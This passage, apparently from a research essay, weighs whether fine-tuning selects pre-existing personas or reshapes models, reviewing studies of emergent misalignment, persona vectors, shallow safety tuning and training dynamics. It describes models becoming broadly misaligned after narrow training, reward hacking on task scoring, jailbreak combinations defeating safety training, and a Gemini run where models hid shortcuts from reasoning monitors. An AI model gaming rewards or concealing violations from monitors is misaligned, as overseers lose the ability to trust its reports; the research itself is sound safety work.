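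Proponents of the persona selection model don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a tuned model does, or that it is a single consistent person. They also accept that post-training can teach new capabilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The persona selection model is therefore mostly a claim about where a tuned model's traits come from, and it is compatible with post-training that substantially reshapes the model's skills.

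One of their experiments rules out the simplest version, in which post-training changes only what the Assistant says. They wrote a user's message that offered a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected the user's text too.

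### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known test of persona selection comes from work on emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose responses contained security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives misalignment rates of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

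Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code also did little harm when the user asked for the code as material for a security course. This second control is more informative because it changed the apparent intent while keeping the code nearly the same.

These controls have given different results in different models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison between insecure and secure code on four model families. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93 to 42 after fine-tuning on insecure code and was 94 after fine-tuning on secure code. Qwen3 235B's score also started at 93, but it fell to 82 with secure code and to 61 with insecure code.

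The educational control failed in Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions fine-tuned on the educational data. At the first training step, insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the educational data did. The difference was about 7% of the effect that both datasets shared, so most of the effect in this smaller model was unrelated to intent.

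### Why narrow data could have broad effects

An invented example shows why selecting a persona would generalise. Suppose that before fine-tuning the Assistant has a 99.6% probability of being honest, a 0.1% probability of being malicious, and a 0.3% probability of being a narrow saboteur, who slips flaws into code but behaves well elsewhere. The malicious persona and the saboteur each write insecure code without a warning half the time, and the honest persona does so 5% of the time. Each insecure example in the training data therefore multiplies the odds against honesty by ten. After ten examples, the honest persona has a probability of less than one in ten million, and the malicious one has risen to 25%. Answers about medicine and politics are then more likely to be malicious too, although the data contained only code.

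If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, all three personas provide it, so the example favours none of them and the malicious persona stays at 0.1%. The same reasoning explains why broad misalignment mostly doesn't appear when developers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting.

Training on more insecure code can't change the final split of 25% to 75%, because the malicious persona and the saboteur are equally likely to write it. The split depends only on their starting probabilities, which nobody has measured in a real model. Persona selection can therefore predict that misbehaviour will spread, but not how often it will occur. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that persona selection doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be.

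Other examples don't involve harm. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, in one case giving the number of US states as 38. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German.

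Emergent misalignment can also follow from reinforcement learning under realistic conditions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on the scoring of its tasks and became broadly misaligned. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character. That is hard to explain unless the model's response to the reward depended on what cheating implied about the cheater. Standard alignment training made the model behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent.

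### Persona features and vectors

If fine-tuning selects an existing persona, researchers should be able to find that persona in the network and control it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that emergent misalignment isn't specific to code. Fine-tuning on bad advice in any of eight other areas, from health to car maintenance, also caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct advice didn't.

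They then trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine were active on sarcasm.

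OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports the opposite change in a feature for the helpful assistant. That feature's activity fell more than any other's in the misaligned models, and increasing it again reduced misalignment to below 1%.

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks, Lindsey and Olah report that adding a vector produced its trait, and that system prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning data all shifted the model along the same directions. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour partly through directions that prompts already used.

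Most of these experiments started with post-trained models. The best evidence about base models comes from Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks, Lindsey and Olah also describe. They found a direction that tracks how strongly a post-trained model acts as the Assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

By the biochemists' rule, finding a persona in the model before training shows that selection is possible, but not that training worked that way. To test whether it did, Nadaf had the model read each response twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions representing the kind of person speaking. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers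 fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Its score for this narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero, so the intervention may have stopped the model from representing any bad adviser at all. The result would be close to decisive if the model had still learned the task. Removing the directions after training was much less effective, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment, so the persona directions seem more important for forming the misbehaviour than for maintaining it.

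Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features back to text. They studied four open models. Steering one of them, Gemma 3 27B, with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features and found many stories of villains, domination and manipulation. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' real pretraining data, which the developers haven't published.

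Fine-tuning on the villain documents did not reliably cause misalignment and mostly made the models incoherent. But when GPT-4o mini used the documents as seeds for new questions and answers, training on those made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the seeds were random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role without teaching a new one. A web page pasted in as a response is weak evidence of what kind of assistant would write it, so the failure of the original documents is compatible with persona selection. But nobody predicted that failure, and some other property of the artificial text may have mattered.

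### Rival explanations for the broad effect

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Erosion also doesn't explain the 38 states.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming harmful elsewhere, but that the general solution, being harmful everywhere, is more stable and more efficient. This is compatible with persona selection, since a villainous character already present in the base model could make the general solution easier to learn. The result can also be explained without personas if harmfulness is one direction in the network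 and "harmful only in medicine" requires two. They also note that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to distrust explanations that make it look obvious in hindsight.

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages the machinery a model uses to tell personas apart, which is closer to the reshaping account. They asked each model to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less repeatable. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models kept these ratings high, so their answers didn't match those of the toxic characters they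 had supposedly become.

That mismatch is hard to explain as a simple switch of persona. The rest of the evidence for collapse is less convincing, because training on secure code also caused much of the damage. The average repeatability score fell by 60% after training on secure code and by 75% after insecure code. Inside Qwen3, the personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, but the loss was only half a percentage point greater than with secure code on average across layers, and 7 points greater at the last layer. Costa and Vicente accept that selection and collapse may occur together.

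*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes to estimate how far a model's activations represent a statement as true. When models played Darwin or Thucydides, they seemed mostly to keep representing modern facts as true. Emergent misalignment shifted the probe readings further and made models defend their claims more often when challenged, even when the researchers matched the amount of training. The paper concludes that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment "partially reshapes a worldview". Fine-tuning could do both, first selecting an existing villain persona and then changing what the network represents as true.

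### Unreadable reasoning

Persona selection is most plausible for brief fine-tuning and may not describe long reinforcement learning runs. If training only chose among human-like characters, a model's written reasoning should continue to read like a person's. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes any reasoning that helps the model reach a rewarded answer more likely, whether or not a person could follow it. With enough of this training, the text may become hard to read or stop reflecting how the model got its answer. A long run might therefore produce something unlike any persona, even if a short one looks like persona selection.

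There is little direct evidence for this. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. A reward for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered performance. That drop suggests that training pushes models away from readable text, although bilingual people mix languages too. Reasoning that misstates how a model reached its answer is weaker evidence than unreadable reasoning, because people also give false accounts of their motives.

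Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for insecure code or bad advice. The model became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy persona" or named well-known jailbreak characters. Because a reward contains far less information than a written response, they infer that training drew on something the model already represented. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. On-policy selection would predict this if that version produced more bad responses for the reward to reinforce. However, they chose checkpoints from before the models became too incoherent, which would have excluded the least readable reasoning.

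Marks, Lindsey and Olah say it is unclear whether their persona selection model predicts readable reasoning. It does if the network treats the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, but the reasoning could take any form if the network uses it as working space for producing the Assistant's answer. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the persona selection model harder to refute until someone can tell how a network treats its reasoning.

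They also concede that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any personas, as when networks that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to imitate. They expect larger post-training runs to provide more opportunities for this in language models. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their impression, which they had not tested by measurement, was that persona selection had not become a worse guide.

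In a comment on *The persona selection model*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects large-scale reinforcement learning to distort the existing persona rather than replace it. In the scenario, a model trained to be honest still describes itself as "honest", but further training changes what counts as honesty until being honest no longer interferes with finishing tasks. This resembles the hybrid form of binding, in which a ligand binds to one of a protein's existing shapes and the protein then changes further.

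### Selection by reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers cognitive patterns of any kind, such as motivations, and not only characters. It expects training to favour patterns whose resulting behaviour gets them selected. A model might end up pursuing reward for its own sake. It might instead acquire a patchwork of habits that each work in some situations, or almost any long-term goal, which it pursues by performing well in training.

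All of these motives can earn high reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model has, just as the insecure code was consistent with both the malicious persona and the saboteur. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also admits an important omission, the effect of a model's reflection on its own motivations. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that to tell such hypotheses apart, researchers need evidence from model internals and from interventions that bring the possible motives into conflict.

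Persona selection can be a special case of behavioural selection, in which pretraining supplies human-like candidates and makes some much more probable than others. The two differ when training rewards something that doesn't belong to any character. In an example from Marks, Lindsey and Olah, developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch personas whenever the user seems bored. Reward would strengthen this switching rule because it keeps users engaged, but someone who studied only the personas would miss it, because none of them has that aim.

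### What would count against each view

It would be strong evidence against persona selection if training on a narrow task changed behaviour just as broadly in a model whose pretraining text contained no characters that combined the relevant traits. A long training run that produced stable goals unlike those of any person, fictional character or AI in the pretraining data would also count against it, at least as a full account of a tuned model. The failure of the educational control at 14 billion parameters is weaker evidence against persona selection. In that case, the breadth of the change did not depend on what the training data implied about their author.

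A trait would count against the behavioural selection model if it grew during training even though it lowered the reward and wasn't a by-product of anything useful. Marks, Lindsey and Olah mention a possible case. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. The panic looks more like a human character's reaction than a strategy for earning reward. But it is a counterexample only if it lowered the model's reward during training, and nobody outside Google can check that.

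Costa and Vicente's collapse hypothesis would fail as a general explanation if a model became broadly misaligned while still playing other characters as consistently and distinctly as before. The argument from unreadable reasoning would no longer be convincing if reasoning stayed readable and faithful through much longer reinforcement learning runs, with no reward for readability and no later training to restore it.

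## What happens to the behaviours that training did not favour?

Fine-tuning makes some behaviours more common and others rarer. If it selects behaviours the model already has, the rarer ones should still be recoverable, whereas if it reshapes the model, some should be gone.

The formula for the ideal RLHF policy predicts that a little of the old behaviour will remain. A reward gap of $9.1\beta$ was enough to raise a behaviour from 0.1% of responses to 90%. The same gap in the other direction lowers a behaviour from 50% to about one response in 9,000. The KL penalty does little to prevent this reduction, because even removing a behaviour of frequency $p$ altogether produces a divergence of only $-\ln(1-p)$. That is 0.69 for a behaviour that appears half the time, compared with 13.6 for raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 99%.

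On-policy training also has trouble removing a behaviour completely, because it can only penalise responses that the model produces. A behaviour that appears in one of every 9,000 responses would occur about three times in a run of 30,000, so training would have very few chances to penalise it.

### Why recovery is weak evidence

When a little further training brings an old behaviour back, the behaviour may have survived intact or the model may have learned it again. The two are easy to confuse in Jain and colleagues' story-writing models. With further training, the model that had learned to stop writing plot twists soon wrote them again, but the model that had never seen a twist also learned to write them. Only the first model's greater speed suggests that something had survived in it.

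Reversing a change doesn't show which mechanism produced it either. A protein that closes around its ligand by induced fit opens again when the ligand leaves. Similarly, later training can remove a behaviour that earlier training created from scratch.

A failed attempt at recovery is also hard to interpret, since a different prompt or a longer training run might have succeeded.

### Do tuned models spring back?

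Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argued that tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. When new data disturb the model, it should give up more of its fit to a small dataset than to a large one. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less:

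$$F \propto |D_i|\;\Delta \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and corresponds to stiffness. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution $P_\theta$ is from that of the dataset, and $\Delta$ is the change in this distance. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model should move 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

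The derivation assumes that the model compresses all its data together. In practice, models train on data in sequence, and the latest data can affect a model far out of proportion to their share of the total.

Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during SFT. They trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. The second kind of training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the responses are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model tended to return to its earlier behaviour.

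Their other main experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples did better before the negative training but worse after it. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, and it was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this rebound.

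*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes rebound to a restoring force that gets stronger as deeper alignment takes the model further from its stable state. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the spring formula alone, because on the simplest reading more alignment data make a stiffer spring, which should stretch less. The paper also links reversion to training examples that differ greatly from what the aligned model would predict.

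Rebound is also weak evidence of a drift towards pretraining, because the later data taught the opposite behaviour. A model trained on unsafe answers will become less safe whether or not it tends to return to its pretrained behaviour. Training on ordinary data would be a better test, and one experiment on steering included it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five already tuned models on 262,144 general instruction examples. The models' average refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 90% to 94%. Pretrained models in earlier tests refused only about half of such requests, so a strong general drift towards pretraining should have lowered the rate. However, about 0.1% of the examples contained refusals, and those 260 or so may have been enough to preserve the behaviour.

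### How deep does safety tuning go?

A model can avoid a harmful response just by starting differently. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma token by token. They found that safety tuning mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. If a harmful response got past those tokens, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

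This looks like selection, since the old continuations are still there behind a rarer opening. But ideal reweighting would often go deeper. Once the model has written an opening $o$, the best policy for the rest of the response, $z$, is

$$\pi^*(z \mid x, o) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, o)\, e^{r(x,\,oz)/\beta}$$

If every continuation of a harmful opening scores equally badly, the reward factor cancels, and the tuned model should continue exactly as the starting model would. But if the starting model abandons a harmful answer partway through 0.1% of the time, and doing so raises the reward by $9.1\beta$, the best policy would abandon it 90% of the time. Shallow safety therefore suggests that training stopped short of the best policy. A likely reason is that harmful openings soon become rare in on-policy training, so the model is rarely trained to recover from them.

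Later work suggests that how far into a response the suppression extends depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with DPO in stages, using 200 unsafe responses. Staged training suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. It makes sense that even ordinary DPO had some effect at those positions, because DPO trains on whole rejected responses, including parts that the model would no longer reach by itself.

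*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that probes on tuned models' activations could separate harmful from harmless text deep into a response, and did so better as the response grew longer. This held when the probes read the activations at inserted markers like those that open the assistant's turn. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the response. So a model may continue a harmful answer even though its activations contain the information it would need to stop. Running the same probes on base models would show whether tuning created this signal or only connected it to refusals at the start of a response.

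### Steering first, then fine-tuning

In their main experiment, Glass and colleagues altered a behaviour directly and then tested whether fine-tuning would restore it. In each of five tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they found a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests and another associated with brief answers. They then edited the weights to weaken or remove the refusal direction in one copy and to amplify the brevity direction in another.

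They fine-tuned each edited model in two ways. For SFT, they used the 262,144 instruction examples. For RLHF, they ran PPO for about 420 steps on prompts from Anthropic's preference data, with a separate reward model scoring the responses. They measured refusals on 100 harmful requests and length on 300 questions that asked for a very brief summary. These are the averages over the five models:

| | Before steering | After steering | Steering, then SFT | Steering, then RLHF |
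|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT restored most of the refusals on average, while RLHF left both alterations almost unchanged. The effects of SFT differed widely between models. Refusals recovered to 45% in Llama 3 8B and 86% in Qwen3 14B. Brevity persisted after SFT in the three Llama models but disappeared completely in SOLAR-10.7B.

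SFT also raised the edited SOLAR's refusal rate from 4% to 62%, close to the 60% it had before the edit. But SFT raised the unedited SOLAR's rate from 60% to 79%, so the edit still had some effect.

Glass and colleagues warn against reading the table as a comparison of SFT with RLHF, because the two runs used different data and settings, including a learning rate ten times higher for SFT. They attribute the results to how strongly each run's training signal opposed the edit. The SFT data included explicit refusals but little that opposed brevity.

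The model may also have had far fewer refusals to learn from in the RLHF run than in the SFT run. The SFT data contained roughly 260 written refusals. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the RLHF data also opposed the edit, which would be about 110 of roughly 107,000 responses. A model that refuses 6% of harmful requests would have produced only six or seven refusals for the reward to reinforce. On-policy selection predicts little recovery under those conditions. Researchers could test this explanation by giving both methods the same prompts and varying how many of them are harmful requests.

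The return of refusals under SFT doesn't show that the original refusals had survived. Thirteen examples were enough for LIMA to respond safely to most sensitive prompts, so the edited models could have relearned much of the behaviour from about 260 refusals.

Glass and colleagues also checked whether SFT had simply reversed the edit. If $E$ is the change that steering made to the weights and $U$ is the change that fine-tuning made afterwards, the fraction of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

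$$\mathrm{rev} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

where the angle brackets multiply matching entries of the two matrices and add up the results. A value of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had fully undone the edit. Across 20 runs, the average was 0.09% and the highest 0.79%. Refusals had come back without the old weights.

This is some evidence for reshaping, since the network now produced refusals in a partly different way. But Glass and colleagues didn't trace the new path, and it may consist of circuits that already existed. Fine-tuning also changed the weights along the steering direction about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, though mostly in a pattern unlike the original one. The network might therefore be using the old refusal direction again, with different inputs activating it. The measurements covered only the matrices that contained the edit, so they could have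 missed changes elsewhere.

Finding the edit still in the weights doesn't show that it still works, so developers who release an edited model need to test the behaviour again after further training.

### Does safety training only amplify old refusals?

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) apply the selection account to safety in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They argue that reinforcement learning redistributes probability among abilities the model already has, so safety training only makes existing refusals more frequent. The model can still produce harmful content, and its refusals may fail in situations unlike those in training.

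The two RLVR studies cited for the premise about reinforcement learning, by Yue and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, disagree with each other. Neither shows what preference training does to refusals.

Their own experiment tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on seven categories of harmful request. A single known method of getting around safety training succeeded 14.3% of the time and a combination of methods 71.4%, which correspond to one and five of the seven categories. If the categories are the unit of measurement, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Adding a third method to the best pair made no difference, so the results don't show success rising steadily as more methods are combined.

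The experiment shows that the model could still produce harmful content, which few researchers would doubt, but it doesn't show where the refusals came from, because Shida and colleagues never tested the base model. The results would look the same if training had built an entirely new but incomplete mechanism for refusing and left the model's knowledge of poisons untouched. The refusals that earlier researchers found in pretrained models are much better evidence for Shida and colleagues' claim. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b to reason explicitly about safety, so its failures can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

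### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which training discouraged a behaviour only when the model wrote about it. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In one small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

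Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

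If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, those the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. The vocabulary of cheating declined much faster than the shortcuts the model mentioned. Anyone who judged the run by that vocabulary would have thought the problem was much closer to being solved.

Selection can easily explain these numbers. The model already took 11.2% of its shortcuts silently at the start, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. The rise to 36.4% multiplies the odds of silence by about 4.5, which requires a reward gap of only $1.5\beta$ under the ideal formula. But these are population figures, so the biochemists' rule applies. Training might have favoured an existing habit of leaving things out, or it might have taught the model to work out a shortcut without writing down the steps. Only evidence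 from inside the network could show which happened.

The incentive would be much the same whether RLHF selects existing behaviours or reshapes the model. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing tasks and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Suppose a violation adds 1 point to the task reward and the penalty is 5 points. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, each one still gains 0.5 points on average, and training favours violations as long as the monitor catches fewer than 20% of them. Training favours undetected violations even more strongly, so further training can make the monitor less effective.

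Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not avoid the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on Qwen3-4B, describes how rewarding only the final answer could still change the reasoning. The answer depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that looks safe may make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both.

### What to test for

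On the selection account, testers should assume a disfavoured behaviour is still there and estimate how rare it is. Even after 1,000 tests without a violation, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, and that limit applies only to prompts like those tested. Baum warns that a model may learn to follow safety rules in situations that resemble alignment training and ignore them when working on a task. Testers therefore need to observe models during realistic work as well as in conversation.

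On the reshaping account, testing the base model is not enough, because later training could give the model a new way of carrying out an old behaviour. Developers would have to repeat their tests after each stage of training and examine what the model did. In Google's run, that means checking the solutions for shortcuts, regardless of what the model wrote about them in its reasoning.

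## Which experiments could separate selection from reshaping?

Biochemists could not identify the binding route from the populations before and after binding, so they measured how fast binding proceeds. For a language model, the closest counterpart is how fast a behaviour spreads during training. If training selects a behaviour the model already has, that speed should depend on how common the behaviour was at the start.

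### How long does a rare behaviour take to spread?

The following calculation is original, although each step is standard. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, A and B, and that A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The model chooses A with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts. The average reward is then $p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. The plain policy gradient moves $z$ in proportion to this slope. With time in suitable units,

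$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

Rarity slows learning in two ways. The model seldom produces A, so training seldom rewards it. And when A's probability is small, the softmax turns a given change in $z$ into only a small change in that probability.

The natural gradient divides the slope by $p(1-p)$, which measures how strongly $z$ affects the model's whole distribution. This gives $dp/dt = p(1-p)$. In imitation, as in SFT, every training example shows A, so the model doesn't have to produce it first, and $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$. The time to go from a starting frequency $p_0$ to 50% is then

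$$T_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

$$T_{\text{natural}} = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}, \qquad T_{\text{imitation}} = 2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

The units differ between methods, so only comparisons within a column mean anything:

| Starting frequency | Plain policy gradient | Natural gradient | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
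| 1% | 108 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Slowdown from 10% to 0.1% | 76-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.6-fold |

When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, the slowdown is about 12-fold if the groups are large. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter as much as the starting frequency.

The shape of the curve can also mislead. Under the plain policy gradient, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% spends 89% of the time it takes to reach 50% below 1%, and about 1% between 10% and 50%. On a graph this looks like a long failure followed by a sudden discovery, although the behaviour was there from the beginning. Under the natural gradient, the same behaviour reaches 10% after 4.7 units of time and then follows the same curve as one that started at 10%.

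How quickly a behaviour appears during training can help distinguish selection from reshaping, but as with proteins, speed doesn't always settle the question. A slow start could mean that training is selecting a rare behaviour or that it first has to build the behaviour. To tell which, researchers need to measure separately how often the starting model shows the behaviour.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a formula for how one small training step changes a model's alignment score. The formula contains a product of probabilities, $\pi^+\pi^-$, that plays the same role as $p(1-p)$ above, and a term that links the training example to the prompt under test. In a real network, training on other prompts can therefore make A more common, an effect the two-behaviour calculation leaves out.

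### Evidence from real training runs

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) compare fine-tuning to the freezing of a liquid into a crystal. They gave 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a digit or rolling a die, to two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. For each task, they started the response with 100 different openings, including "According to my calculations, the number is" and a drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

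In the base models, the favourite numbers depended heavily on the opening. After SFT, they were nearly the same for every opening and closely matched the base model's numbers after one particular opening, a distribution that Samanta and colleagues call the seed. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers further, increasing the share that fell on the seed's most common numbers by a factor of about 1.43 in OLMo 2 and 1.28 in Tülu 3. The pattern did not hold for whole numbers from 1 to 500.

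This looks like selection, but the tasks made any other result unlikely, since a model asked for a digit has only ten valid answers. Samanta and colleagues also chose the seed afterwards, by picking whichever of 100 base distributions was closest to the SFT results, and one may be close by chance. OLMo 2's base model also contained a good seed for Tülu 3, even though Tülu 3 wasn't trained from that model. Finding a match therefore doesn't show that the trained behaviour grew from it, though Samanta and colleagues take the result as a sign that crystallisation is general. The study also compares only four checkpoints per family, which is too few to test predictions about speed.

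Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. In their text games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They wrote nine million games for each corpus and pretrained small models on them from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters. They varied how the players behaved in each corpus, so that the rate of switching from key to hammer after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO and rewarded them only for escaping the room.

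At the highest frequency, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or below, none of the 90 runs did, and training made the switch even rarer. In the two-behaviour calculation, A always grows because the calculation averages over infinitely many samples. In a real run, the model may rarely sample the hammer while the key keeps earning rewards.

The model can learn the switch from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt switches and wins. Before training began, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the probability of this for every group in a planned run and added the probabilities to get the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was about 10% with 10 expected successes, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

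When successes are rare, the expected number of them is nearly proportional to the success rate per attempt, so a switch that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many groups. This matches the $1/p_0$ in the plain policy gradient, not the logarithm in the natural gradient. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. However, the figure of 35 is specific to this world and recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised it two- to threefold.

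Nearly all the runs also learned the switch for either all nine test rules or none of them. Each rule had its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the rules and 53 learned it for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. Training had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

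This weakens one of the biochemists' best arguments when applied to training. A protein can't bind by conformational selection faster than its unbound form becomes active, but a behaviour in a model can spread faster than that behaviour's own successes would allow, if training reinforces a habit it shares with other behaviours, so any speed limit has to apply to the habit as a whole.

### Choosing among known strategies

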